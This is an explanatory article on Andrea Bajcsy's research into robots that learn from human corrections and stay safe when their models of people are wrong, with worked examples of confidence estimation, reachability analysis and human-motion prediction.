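# Andrea Bajcsy on robots that learn from human corrections and stay safe when their models of people are wrong

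## Andrea Bajcsy and the problem of wrong models of people

Andrea Bajcsy is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute who studies how robots can learn from people and act safely around them. Her field is human-robot interaction, and much of the mathematics she uses comes from control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time. A robot that shares a street or a kitchen with people has to predict what they will do and infer what they want. Its models of them are always wrong in some way, and Bajcsy studies how the robot should handle those errors.

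In her doctoral dissertation, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car in San Francisco that encounters someone playing soccer at the roadside or someone deliberately blocking traffic. The car's predictions are based on data about how people usually behave, and neither person is behaving that way. If the car still relies on those predictions, it can confidently plan a path that ends in a collision. Her lab at the CMU Robotics Institute presents another example, in which a robot arm carries coffee mugs. A person pushes the arm down because she wants the mugs closer to the table, but the arm learns to carry them at an angle and the coffee spills. The arm cannot represent a preference about height above the table, so it interprets her push as a preference about something it can represent.

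Bajcsy earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Maryland, College Park, in 2016 and a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022, according to a conference biography, ICLR's *Andrea Bajcsy* (2024). Anca Dragan, who works on human-robot interaction, and Claire Tomlin, a control theorist, co-chaired her dissertation committee, and her dissertation combines their fields. She was a research intern at the chip maker NVIDIA in the summer of 2021, according to NVIDIA's *Andrea Bajcsy*.

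Bajcsy directs the Interactive and Trustworthy Robotics Lab, or Intent Lab, at Carnegie Mellon. Its roster lists four doctoral students (Hyun Joe Jeong, Junwon Seo, Kensuke Nakamura and Yilin Wu), and its robots include a Franka arm and a four-legged Go1. Two earlier doctoral students, Ravi Pandya and Ran Tian, took research posts at the self-driving company Nuro and at NVIDIA. In an earlier statement of her aims, Bajcsy described robots that are safe "despite imperfect human models", such as cars that slow down around erratic pedestrians. Her current faculty profile adds hazards like tearing and spilling, and values that users find hard to specify. She received a Packard Fellowship in October 2026, and *Bajcsy Awarded Packard Fellowship for Science and Engineering* (Kohlhaas, 2026) describes her work as combining robotics, machine learning and AI safety.

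### When no explanation fits

A human model is a robot's mathematical description of what a person wants or will do next. It can be as simple as assuming that a pedestrian will keep her present speed and direction, or as elaborate as a neural network trained on a large amount of driving data. Most of the models in the dissertation assume that the person is trying to maximize some quantity, called her objective, and the robot infers the details of that objective from her behavior. The robot's hypothesis space is the set of explanations it can consider for that behavior. For a pedestrian in an office, the space might hold two destinations, a door and a desk. For the arm, it might hold every way of weighting two features of the motion, such as the mug's tilt and its distance from a laptop.

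A model is misspecified when no explanation in its hypothesis space fits the person well. This happens, for example, if the pedestrian is walking to a window and the hypothesis space doesn't include the window as a goal, or if the person at the table cares about height and none of the hypotheses account for height.

Keeping track of uncertainty does not solve this problem. A robot that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule compares its hypotheses with one another, and their probabilities must add up to one. Suppose its model gives the pedestrian's last few steps a probability of 1 in 1,000 if she is heading for the door and 1 in 10,000 if she is heading for the desk. Starting from even odds, the robot ends up 91 percent sure of the door. That result depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so it does not reflect how poorly both hypotheses explain her steps. As Bajcsy points out,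 methods of this sort can identify the likeliest explanation on the robot's list but cannot reveal that all of them are wrong.

In a chapter, Bajcsy, Andreea Bobu, Jaime Fisac, Sampada Deglurkar and Dragan give two reasons to doubt that simply adding hypotheses is enough. Even a very rich hypothesis space may leave out what a particular person cares about, and a robot that keeps rebuilding the space to suit new data risks fitting it to whatever it saw last. The co-authors want the robot to recognize when it cannot understand the input it is getting.

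### Inferring how far to trust a model

To judge whether any hypothesis fits, the robot needs some standard for how closely a person ought to follow one. People do not always take the best action even by their own lights, so the standard has to allow for noise. The dissertation uses the noisily rational model, or Boltzmann model, which has its roots in econometrics and mathematical psychology:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

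An action's value is the total the person can expect if she begins with that action and does as well as she can afterwards. The confidence parameter β sets how closely the robot expects her to follow the model. When β is zero, the robot treats every action as equally likely, and as β grows, it comes to expect only the best one. One principled argument for the exponential form is that, among all the probability distributions over a person's movements that match the average features of her observed behavior, it has the greatest entropy, which means it assumes the least about everything else.

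Suppose a pedestrian is some way from a door and can step one meter forward, sideways or back. A forward step adds nothing to the length of her walk, a sideways step adds about one meter, and a backward step adds two, because she has to walk that meter again. The values of the three steps are then 0, −1 and −2. The robot starts by giving equal probability to β = 5, which means its model fits her closely, and β = 0.1, which means the model hardly fits her at all.

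| Step | Value | Likelihood if β = 5 | Likelihood if β = 0.1 | Probability of β = 5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Sideways | −1 | 0.007 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Back | −2 | 0.00005 | 0.30 | 0.00015 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each β by the likelihood of what the person did, then rescales the results to add up to one. If she steps back, the likelihood under low confidence is more than 6,000 times the likelihood under high confidence, and nearly all the probability moves to β = 0.1.

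A forward step raises the robot's confidence in its model much less than a backward step lowers it, because someone moving almost at random would also step forward about a third of the time. After a single backward step, it would take nine forward ones to bring the odds back to even, and by then she might be through the door. The algorithm that Bajcsy developed with Fisac, David Fridovich-Keil, Sylvia Herbert, Steven Wang, Tomlin and Dragan therefore lets β change over time. Before each update, the robot allows for a small probability, ε, that β has been drawn afresh from the original prior, so earlier surprising steps gradually count for less. With ε at 0.1, three forward steps are enough to bring the odds back to even in this example. The group found that tracking just five values of β did much better than fixing one in advance.

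Other researchers often call β the rationality coefficient, which implies that any mismatch is the person's fault. Bajcsy and her co-authors prefer "model confidence", which is the better name. A pedestrian who steps around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, and the mismatch arises because the robot's model does not include the spill.

The robot can also infer β together with the hypotheses. A very low β works like a "none of the above" answer, because the robot then expects nearly random steps whichever destination it supposes, and the person's actual steps barely change its beliefs about where she is going. If β is low under every hypothesis, the robot has evidence that its model is misspecified and can avoid learning the wrong lesson.

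That evidence can mislead whether β is low or high. As Bajcsy and her co-authors acknowledge, a low β does not show whether the hypothesis space lacks something or the Boltzmann model itself describes people badly. The robot can also infer a high β when its hypothesis space lacks the feature people care about. In one of their tests, people guided a robot arm to keep it away from a person's body. The robot's hypothesis space had a feature for a laptop but none for the body. Some demonstrations happened to keep the arm away from the laptop as well, and from one of these the robot confidently concluded that the laptop was what mattered. The more a hypothesis space can express, the more often some wrong hypothesis in it will happen to fit, and only more varied data can expose the mistake.

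### From a doubtful prediction to a safe action

When a robot detects that its predictions are poor, it must still decide how to move. For this, Bajcsy uses reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a robot can still avoid a failure and those from which it no longer can. A state is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a robot's distance from a wall and its speed.

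Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall at 2 meters per second, and its brakes can slow it by 2 meters per second every second. It needs one second and one meter to stop. If it is less than a meter away at that speed, it will hit the wall, even though it has not touched anything yet. The unsafe set is made up of states like these, from which nothing the robot does can prevent failure, given the assumed behavior of everyone involved. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, so at 4 meters per second the unsafe set extends four meters from the wall.

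Most systems have no such tidy formula. The Hamilton-Jacobi form of the analysis, which Bajcsy uses, starts from a function that measures how far a state is from failure. It is positive outside the forbidden region and negative inside it. For each starting state the method then finds the closest that the robot will come to failure if it does its utmost to stay away:

V(state) = the maximum, over everything the robot could do, of the minimum distance from failure along the way

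A state is unsafe if V is zero or less. For the braking robot moving at 2 meters per second, V is its distance from the wall minus one meter, so at 0.6 meters V is −0.4. A computer finds V by working backwards in time, calculating each state's value from the values of the states the robot could reach a moment later. On a grid, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. With 100 grid points for each quantity, two quantities need 10,000 points and five need 10 billion.

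The computation also yields the best evasive action in each state, which engineers can use to build a safety filter. The filter overrides the robot's chosen action only when that action would lead into the unsafe set. In Bajcsy's example, a neural network uses camera images to steer a vehicle through a room. The network usually steers well but sometimes turns too sharply near a chair. The filter leaves the network in control until the vehicle reaches the edge of the unsafe set, then steers the vehicle away. This method requires the robot to know where the chair is.

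If a person stands where the wall was, the distance the robot needs depends heavily on how it assumes she will behave. If it assumes that she will stand still, one meter is again enough to stop in. If she might walk toward it at 1 meter per second, she covers a meter while it brakes, so it needs two. The traditional analysis treats the encounter as a game in which the person does everything she physically can to cause a crash. A robot that plans on this basis is very safe but often useless, because it gives way to everyone. "Humans aren't always optimal adversaries," as Bajcsy puts it. But if the robot relaxes the assumption, its safety guarantee holds only for people who behave as the milder model predicts. Bajcsy describes this problem as core to the dissertation, and she uses estimates of β as one way to decide when to trust the milder model.

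### Learning as something that moves

The central thesis of the dissertation is that safe interaction requires treating a robot's learning algorithm as a dynamical system too, one that human data "controls". In a dynamical system a state changes by a fixed rule in response to inputs. For the braking robot the state is distance and speed, and the input is the brake. For a learning robot, the state includes its current estimate of the person, the inputs are the things she does, and the rule is the learning algorithm. (The robot does not control her. "Control" is only the name for the input's place in the mathematics.)

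In the pedestrian example, a robot that starts at even odds that its model fits closely can move to only three probabilities after one step, 0.73, 0.02 or 0.00015. If a designer wants that probability above 0.9 before the robot passes close to the pedestrian, the designer can know in advance that this will take at least three steps, however cooperative she is. With Anand Siththaranjan, Tomlin and Dragan, Bajcsy turned questions like this into reachability problems, asking what a robot could learn about a person and the shortest and longest times that learning it could take. A person trying to mislead the robot could delay its learning indefinitely, so when calculating the longest time they suggest counting only actions that are reasonably probable for someone with the intention in question. The grid is again the bottleneck. Their examples involve an unknown destination or a handful of preferences,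 far fewer unknowns than the parameters of a large neural network.

Reachability analysis also requires someone to define failure. Most of the dissertation counts contact as failure, which is the natural choice around walls and pedestrians. In the last chapter, Bajcsy asks "what is the right notion of safety?" and returns to the coffee mugs. The arm spilled the coffee by tilting the mug, which it could do without hitting anything, so a filter against collisions would not have prevented the spill. Bajcsy has since taken the question further with a National Science Foundation grant for work on safety "beyond collision-avoidance" (Lindahl, 2025).

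## Learning what a person wants from physical corrections

Most robots that work near people respond safely to a push but don't change how they do the task. Under impedance control, the most common method, a robot arm moves as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. When the person in the coffee example pushes the arm down, it gives way, and when she lets go, it returns to its original height. She has to keep pushing to hold the mug near the table all the way across.

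In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey, Marcia O'Malley and Anca Dragan argued that a robot should learn from a person's push. People often push a robot on purpose because it is doing something wrong. The robot chose its path because that path scores best under its objective, so a wrong path suggests that the objective is wrong, and the push is evidence about the right one. The four developed the idea over several years, and *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of it.

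### From a push to a new objective

The robot scores a path by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight:

value of a path = θ · Φ(path)

Φ lists the path's total for each feature, such as how close the mug is to the table or how upright the mug is, and θ lists the features' weights. A designer supplies the features. The person knows what the weights should be, but the robot has only a guess, and it plans the path that scores best under that guess.

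In principle, the robot should treat θ as a hidden part of the world's state and each push as evidence about it. This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. Solving one exactly is far too slow for a robot that must react while someone is pushing it. Losey and colleagues cite a toy problem with four state variables that recent solvers could not solve exactly within a second. A seven-joint arm has fourteen, a position and a velocity for each joint, plus the unknown weights.

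To simplify the problem, the robot plans as though it will know θ from the next moment on, which separates planning from learning. It never moves just to gather information or counts on the person's help. It keeps one best estimate of θ instead of a probability for every possible value. It also works with whole paths, so it doesn't have to compute the best action in every state it might reach.

Working with paths requires some way to turn a brief push into a path. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push, keeping the ends fixed and pulling the neighboring points along, much as an elastic band would stretch. It treats the bent path as the one the person intended. It then looks for the weights that make the intended path beat the planned one by as much as possible, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier estimate. After one more approximation, of a sum over every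 path the person might have wanted, calculus gives a short rule:

θ ← θ + α(Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path))

If the intended path runs closer to the table than the planned one, the robot raises the weight on closeness. The learning rate, α, sets how much the robot learns from each push. After each update, the robot plans a path with the new weights and follows it under impedance control, so the person can still feel where the arm is heading and push again. If α is zero, the weights don't change and the robot uses only ordinary impedance control.

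Because the robot changes its objective, a push can affect parts of the task that the person did not correct. Pushing the arm away from one obstacle also makes it stay farther from the next. In a simulation where the robot had to avoid a laptop, the learning robot needed fewer corrections than one that simply adopted each corrected path as its new plan.

The simplifications seem to reduce performance only slightly, but the evidence is thin. In another simulation, the fast method had a normalized regret (the value lost by not following the best path) of 0.62, against 0.55 for a slower method that kept probabilities over θ. But the slower method was also an approximation, since it assumed that θ would be known at the next step, and it was tested with only two values of θ in a two-dimensional world. The comparison therefore cannot show how much a full solution would gain on a real arm.

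Losey and colleagues then tested the method on a seven-joint arm with ten people. In each task, the arm carried a cup but at first tilted it, carried it too high or passed over a laptop. Participants corrected the arm under both impedance control and learning. Learning reduced the force they applied, the time they spent pushing and how far the arm's motion was from the desired one. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.70 under impedance control to 5.10 under learning.

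Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it would "seem to fall into another mode". This follows from the design, since a push can change the whole remaining path at once, and it is a drawback in a machine that people stand next to.

All ten participants had technical backgrounds. The researchers showed each person the path to teach before the task began. Assigning the objectives let them measure the robot's errors exactly, but the study did not cover people who are unsure what they want or who change their minds halfway.

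### One feature at a time

Each task in that study had a single unknown weight. When several weights are unknown, the update rule can change the wrong ones, because it treats everything about a push as intentional. It is hard to push a seven-joint arm straight down without also tilting the cup. In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), the same four researchers proposed updating only one weight after each push.

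Ideally, the robot would find the change to a single feature's weight that best explains the push. That is too slow to compute in real time, so the robot picks the feature that the push changed most. The features need a common scale for this comparison to make sense.

Suppose the weight on closeness to the table starts at 0, the weight on uprightness starts at 1, and α is 1. The person wants the cup lower but doesn't want to tilt it. Her push might raise closeness by 0.4 and reduce uprightness by 0.1. A clumsier push might raise closeness by 0.1 and reduce uprightness by 0.4.

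| Change in closeness and uprightness | Weights after the full update | Weights after the one-feature update |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 and −0.1 | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.4 and 1 |
| +0.1 and −0.4 | 0.1 and 0.6 | 0 and 0.6 |

With the one-feature rule, the robot learns what she meant from the first push, but learns only the accidental change in uprightness from the clumsier one. With the full update, it makes the same mistake about uprightness after the clumsier push but also learns a little about closeness. Restricting the update to one feature helps when people's accidental changes are smaller than their intended ones, but the rule doesn't check whether they are.

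In a second user study, twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, taught the arm under both rules. In one task, only the weight on closeness to the table was wrong, while in the other, the weight on the cup's angle was wrong too. When both weights were wrong, the one-feature rule ended with more accurate weights than the full update. The results were mixed when only the table weight was wrong, because the one-feature rule better preserved the already correct weight on the cup's angle but was worse at learning the table weight.

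This is an odd result for a rule that assumes people want to change one thing at a time. A possible reason is that, as with the clumsy push in the table, the robot learns nothing about height whenever an accidental tilt is the larger change. The co-authors suggest that the rule becomes more useful as teaching gets harder. Across both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction and participants said they had less to undo, but their corrections did not take less time or force.

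Both rules also treat each push as a separate event. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), which Losey co-authored without Bajcsy, shows how this can lead to a wrong conclusion. Two robot arms carry a bag of groceries toward the wrong spot, and a person can push only one at a time. Her first push moves one arm toward the right spot but also stretches or squeezes the bag. Her second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone concludes that she doesn't care about the bag.

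Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of pushes under each candidate objective by adding up the value of every intermediate path and subtracting the person's effort. They compare that score with the best possible score for a sequence of the same length. In a test with nine participants, this method identified the right objective 82 percent of the time. Learning from each push separately was right 31 percent of the time, and using only the final path was right 53 percent of the time. There were only three candidate objectives, so 31 percent is about what guessing would give.

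### Discounting a push that no feature explains

All of these methods assume that the person's objective lies in the robot's hypothesis space. When it doesn't, the update rule still changes the weights the robot has, which is how the arm in the coffee example learned to tilt the mugs.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, addressed this problem with the confidence parameter β, and Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the work. Inferring β jointly with θ is too slow during a push, so they estimate β first by asking how efficient the push was. The robot finds the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the push it received:

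β = k ÷ (2λ × (squared force of the actual push − squared force of the gentlest push))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary, and λ is how much the person is assumed to mind the effort. Suppose k is 2, λ is 1, and the robot's only feature is height. If a person pushes with 3 units of force downward and 0.5 sideways, the gentlest push with the same effect on height is 3 units straight down. The squared forces are 9.25 and 9, so β is 4. If she pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways, the squared forces are 25 and 9, and β is about 0.06. Most of her effort in the second push had no effect on height, which suggests that she wanted something the robot can't represent.

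To interpret these values, Bobu and colleagues recorded corrections from twelve people whose intentions they knew, and learned which values of β to expect when the robot does and does not have the relevant feature. From this the robot calculates a probability, p, that its features can explain a new push. The update becomes:

θ ← θ + α × p × (Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path))

The robot learns as before when p is near one and leaves its weights almost unchanged when p is near zero. Because people often change several features by accident, the robot estimates β separately for each feature.

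Twelve further participants tested this on the arm. They corrected either the cup's height or its angle, and in half the tasks the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. Each person worked with a robot that estimated β and with one that used a fixed value. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β gave significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and the robot's weights shifted less. When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991), so the extra caution did no detectable harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β.

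The benefit is limited to avoiding harm. The robot still cannot learn to keep the cup upright if it has no feature for the cup's angle, and participants did not rate the two methods differently on whether the robot did the task as they wanted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that robots working jointly with a person stop and ask for clarification when β is low under every hypothesis. That seems better than silently dropping the correction, though their user study did not test it.

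They think their method's biggest limitation is that misspecification can look like noise when the hypothesis space is rich, because some wrong hypothesis will often fit. Their experiments used only a few hand-written features. Robots that learn their features from camera images can represent far more objectives, so the problem should be worse for them.

### Learning features from images

A camera image contains thousands of details that a person might or might not care about. Vision networks compress the image into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation, which a robot can use as features. But engineers usually train these networks on tasks such as recognizing objects or putting video frames in order, and that training includes no information about what a particular person wants from her robot.

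*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023), with Bajcsy as last author, uses people's preferences to adjust the representation itself. A person ranks three videos of a robot doing a task, and training shifts the representation until the best video is closer to the second-best than to the worst. The distance between two videos is measured by optimal transport, which matches their frames so that the total distance between matched frames is as small as possible. The robot then earns reward for behavior that is close to videos the person likes.

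The more familiar approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses the same rankings to train a network that scores images directly. Tian and colleagues compared the two in a simulation where an arm had to push objects to a goal together instead of one by one. With 150 rankings, their method succeeded about 70 percent of the time, close to what the arm achieved with the true objective, while direct scoring and the other alternatives did not get much above 10 percent. With only 25 rankings, their method still succeeded about 45 percent of the time. The direct-scoring network tended to focus on irrelevant parts of the image, whereas the adjusted representation focused on the objects and the goal.

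The advantage was much smaller in a simpler simulated world, where direct scoring did nearly as well. A program with a known objective, not people, supplied all the rankings, so the results give little evidence of how the method handles inconsistent answers. The robot's controller also received the exact positions of objects, which isolated the effect of the reward but made the task easier than acting from images. A follow-up by Tian, Yilin Wu, Bajcsy and others, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), applies preference-based alignment to robots whose controllers use images.

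### Reward models that have seen too few failures

To avoid collecting rankings for every new task, engineers have begun to build general-purpose reward models. These are networks that take a video of any robot and the instruction it was given, and score how well it did. The scores can guide the robot's training or help it choose between actions, so a reward model that fails to detect spills will produce robots that spill.

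Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three such models on videos of real robots from RoboArena, a benchmark in which human evaluators score each attempt at a task. For pairs of attempts across 723 tasks, they checked whether each model ranked the two in the same order as the evaluator. The rankings matched 72 to 77 percent of the time for picking up and placing objects, and 52 to 62 percent of the time for tool use. Guessing would match 50 percent of the time.

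The models seem to reward visible progress. In one video, a robot is told to lift a lid and set it down without hitting a bowl. It hits the bowl, and all three models keep giving it high scores. In another, a robot pouring nuts spills some on the table while two models' scores keep rising.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy blame a shortage of failures in the training data. Failures on real hardware are slow and risky to produce, and researchers usually discard the ones that happen because robots that learn by imitation need good examples. One of the three models learned from artificial failures made by altering videos of successes, but these do not look much like robots' real mistakes.

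To test this explanation, they added examples of bad behavior to the prompt of one model, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5. Written descriptions of failures barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. Adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt, to show where the penalty belonged, improved accuracy by about 10 percent even on pouring and tool use.

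This supports the case for collecting failures, but the test was small. Only 30 of the tasks involved pouring and 47 involved tools. The descriptions of failures came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks used in the test, so the gains may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The co-authors also did not retrain any model on a large set of failures, which is what they want the field to do.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy also consider other explanations. One is that the models lack senses such as touch and hearing, but people can judge these behaviors without a robot's force or touch readings. The web data used to train models may already include plenty of accidents, but those accidents rarely involve robots or come with a person's judgment of what went wrong. The researchers argue that having the model estimate its own uncertainty, much as β does for a push, also requires examples of failure. The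 most important error is a high score for something a person would reject, and no one can measure how often a model makes that error using only videos of success.

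## Moving safely around people who are hard to predict

A person can usually push a robot arm again if it misinterprets the first push, but a robot that wrongly predicts where someone will walk may hit them before it can correct the mistake. Bajcsy's dissertation compares ways of predicting people's movements, using the example of a pedestrian who crosses a room while a small quadcopter flies through it. The quadcopter has information about where the pedestrian is going but cannot detect a coffee spill on the floor in front of her, so it has no data indicating that she will turn.

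If the quadcopter relies on a fixed model, it keeps predicting that she will walk straight to her goal even as she walks around the spill, and it may fly into her path. If it instead guards against every motion she is physically capable of, it has almost nowhere to go. At 1 meter per second, she could be anywhere in a circle 4 meters across after two seconds, and the quadcopter's flying area in this example is only 3.66 meters square.

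Bajcsy and her co-authors instead have the robot adjust its confidence in the model based on what it observes. The quadcopter can pass fairly close to the pedestrian while she walks straight, but it gives her more room when she turns.

### Letting predictions spread

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues developed this approach, called confidence-aware prediction, in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). The robot keeps estimating the confidence parameter β from the person's steps, and β falls when she turns away from the goal the robot assumes she has.

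To predict where she will be, the robot starts from her current position and uses the Boltzmann model to calculate the probability of each possible next step. It then does the same from each place those steps lead to, and so on. It repeats the calculation for several values of β and averages the results, giving more weight to the values that best fit her recent steps. This produces a map for each future moment, showing the probability that she is in each part of the room. Most of the probability lies in a narrow strip leading to her goal when β is high, but it spreads out in all directions when β is low.

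The planner rejects any point on a path where the probability of a collision is above a threshold, which Fisac and colleagues set at 1 percent. It also has to allow for momentum and wind, which keep the quadcopter from following a path exactly. A method called FaSTrack uses reachability analysis beforehand to calculate how far the quadcopter could stray, and the planner treats the quadcopter as a box large enough to cover that error. The quadcopter replans continually as its predictions change.

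The planner applies the 1 percent threshold to the collision risk at a path's riskiest moment, so the risk over a whole flight can exceed 1 percent. A path with ten moments of 0.9 percent risk each would pass, although its total risk could be anywhere from 0.9 to 9 percent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic. They argue that treating the moments as independent would be far too pessimistic, because someone who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a moment later. They also argue that replanning lets the robot respond if the risk rises.

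Low confidence also gives less protection than guarding against every movement a person could make. When the confidence β is zero, the predicted steps are random and tend to cancel out. If a person can step in eight directions, the model assigns a probability of about 1 in 33,000 to five steps in a given direction. Someone walking steadily toward an unknown destination moves this way, so predictions for several seconds ahead can miss her even at the lowest confidence. Frequent replanning helps because short-term predictions cover more of the places she could reach. Still, Bajcsy writes that the method cannot provide a strong safety certificate.

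To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared inferring β with fixing it at 10 (high confidence) or 0.05 (low confidence). When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three versions kept similar distances and took similar times. When people walked around a spill, the quadcopter that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed farther from people and reached its destination sooner than with either fixed value. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster.

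Surprisingly, the quadcopter came closer to people when its confidence was fixed at a low value than when it inferred β. This may be because low confidence spreads the probability so thinly that few places exceed the 1 percent threshold.

The people in the recordings could not react to the simulated quadcopter, so the replays satisfied the method's assumption that people ignore the robot but could not test it. The researchers also flew a real quadcopter around a person as a demonstration. A motion-capture system measured positions about 235 times a second, giving the robot much better information than it would have outside a laboratory.

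Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, extended the method to several robots and people. Each robot plans around the paths of higher-priority robots. It predicts each person separately, so when two people step around each other, the predictions for both spread out and the robots keep farther away. In a simulation of part of the Berkeley campus, five robots reached their goals safely among ten pedestrians. Prediction seemed to take up most of the computing time. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) speeds it up with hardware acceleration.

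### Ruling out only the unlikely

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) proposes using a model of the person only to rule out very unlikely actions. This approach falls between relying on the model's probabilities and guarding against every possible motion.

At each step, the robot uses its current beliefs to calculate the probability of each action the person might take. It discards actions with a probability below a threshold, δ, and treats the rest as equally possible. Reachability analysis then finds everywhere the person could go using the remaining actions. Each move would also change the robot's beliefs, and therefore which actions it discards, so the analysis tracks the person's position and the robot's beliefs together.

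Suppose the model gives a step in one direction a probability of 0.2, and the person takes five of these steps in a row. An ordinary probabilistic prediction multiplies the probabilities and gets about 0.0003, so the robot has little reason to avoid the place where the person ends up. If δ is 0.1, the robot keeps that place in its prediction because the probability of each step is above δ.

In one simulation, the robot's model contained two possible goals, and the person walked straight between them toward a third that wasn't in the model. A conventional Bayesian predictor underestimated the probability that she would keep walking straight ahead, and the robot collided with her. With the new method, the robot stayed out of the space ahead of her. The researchers demonstrated the same behavior with a real participant and a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot.

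The predicted region is certain to contain the person only if she takes only actions that are likely given what she really wants, and all such actions pass the robot's threshold. If she takes an action to which the model assigns a very low probability, she can still walk out of the region. Lowering δ reduces this danger but makes the robot more cautious, and at zero the robot guards against everything again. The planner also loses information about which places in the region are more probable.

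### The time it takes to notice a mistake

A robot that adjusts its trust in a model is safer only if it adjusts in time. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, showed how to calculate how long this takes. They treat the learning algorithm as a dynamical system whose state combines the person's position with the robot's belief about her. A designer chooses a target, such as 90 percent confidence that she is heading for the door, and a computer finds:

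V(state) = the minimum, over everything the person could do, of the belief's distance from the target at its closest

The shortest learning time is the earliest time by which V can reach zero. The calculation for the longest learning time uses a maximum over her actions instead.

In one example, a pedestrian walks through a simulated bookstore at 0.6 meters per second. The robot's model assumes that she is heading for the door, and the robot starts with even odds that the model is useful for predicting her movements. Bajcsy and colleagues calculated the shortest time in which it could become 90 percent sure that the model does not explain her behavior. That time ranges from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or about two to six observations, depending on where she starts. In the open space near the door, she can reveal the mismatch by walking directly away. In a cramped corner, she has few moves available,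 and someone heading for the door might make the same ones. A robot that starts with more confidence in its model takes longer to detect the mismatch.

These are best cases, since they assume that she moves in the most revealing way possible. If a robot moves toward this pedestrian at 1 meter per second as she walks toward it, the gap between them shrinks by 1.4 to 4.4 meters before the robot could be confident that its model is wrong. A robot that uses adaptive trust therefore needs enough distance to allow for this delay, especially in cramped places. The exact times depend on the example, in which the robot observes her only about twice a second.

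A robot also needs time to regain trust in its model of a person. In an example by Bansal and colleagues, a robot starts out 90 percent sure that a person is moving at random. If she is actually walking nearly straight ahead, the robot needs 3.2 seconds at best and 11.2 seconds at worst to become 90 percent sure of that.

A planner can use the longest learning time to set when it commits to a prediction. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a self-driving car turning left at an intersection while an oncoming driver might go straight or turn. Under contingency planning, the car follows a path that is safe in both cases until a chosen branching time, then switches to a plan for the case it estimates to be more likely. If the branching time is too early, the car may commit before it has identified the driver's intention. The table gives average results when the car initially treated both cases as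 equally likely.

| Planner | Distance left to destination | Closest gap between cars |
|---|---|---|
| Guard against both cases throughout | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Branch after 0.33 seconds | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Branch after the longest learning time | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |

A negative gap means the cars overlapped. Waiting for the longest learning time kept the average gap positive and still got the car much closer to its destination than guarding against both cases throughout. However, the gaps varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.77 meters for the last planner, so some runs may still have had collisions.

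The analysis can also help designers choose a robot's starting assumptions. In another bookstore example, a robot that begins by assuming that people care mostly about avoiding obstacles takes about 4.7 seconds to learn that someone cares mostly about reaching her goal. If it starts by giving obstacles a quarter of the weight, it needs less than 2.2 seconds to learn any of the preferences in the example.

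### People who react to the robot

The predictions described so far treat people as if they would move the same way whatever the robot did. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause pointed out that a robot that predicts each person separately can conclude that every path through a dense crowd is unsafe and stop moving, even though people get through such crowds all the time. They argued that better predictions of individuals would not solve this, because people get through by making room for one another. Confidence-aware prediction could make the problem worse, because it predicts a wider range of movements when people behave unexpectedly.

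With Ran Tian, Liting Sun, Masayoshi Tomizuka and Dragan, Bajcsy responded by adding cooperation to the human model. They model driving as a game in which one driver leads and the other adapts. The robot car infers which role the other driver has taken and uses β to measure how well the game explains the driver's behavior. It then computes its unsafe set using only the actions the game makes reasonably likely. If the driver stops behaving as the game predicts, β falls and the car goes back to guarding against everything the driver could do.

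Their simulations illustrate why the car needs both parts. A car that guarded against every possible action gave up on merging even though the other driver was cooperating. A car that inferred her role but not β crashed when her behavior stopped fitting the game. These results answer the objection for encounters between two cars but do not show that a robot could get through a dense crowd.

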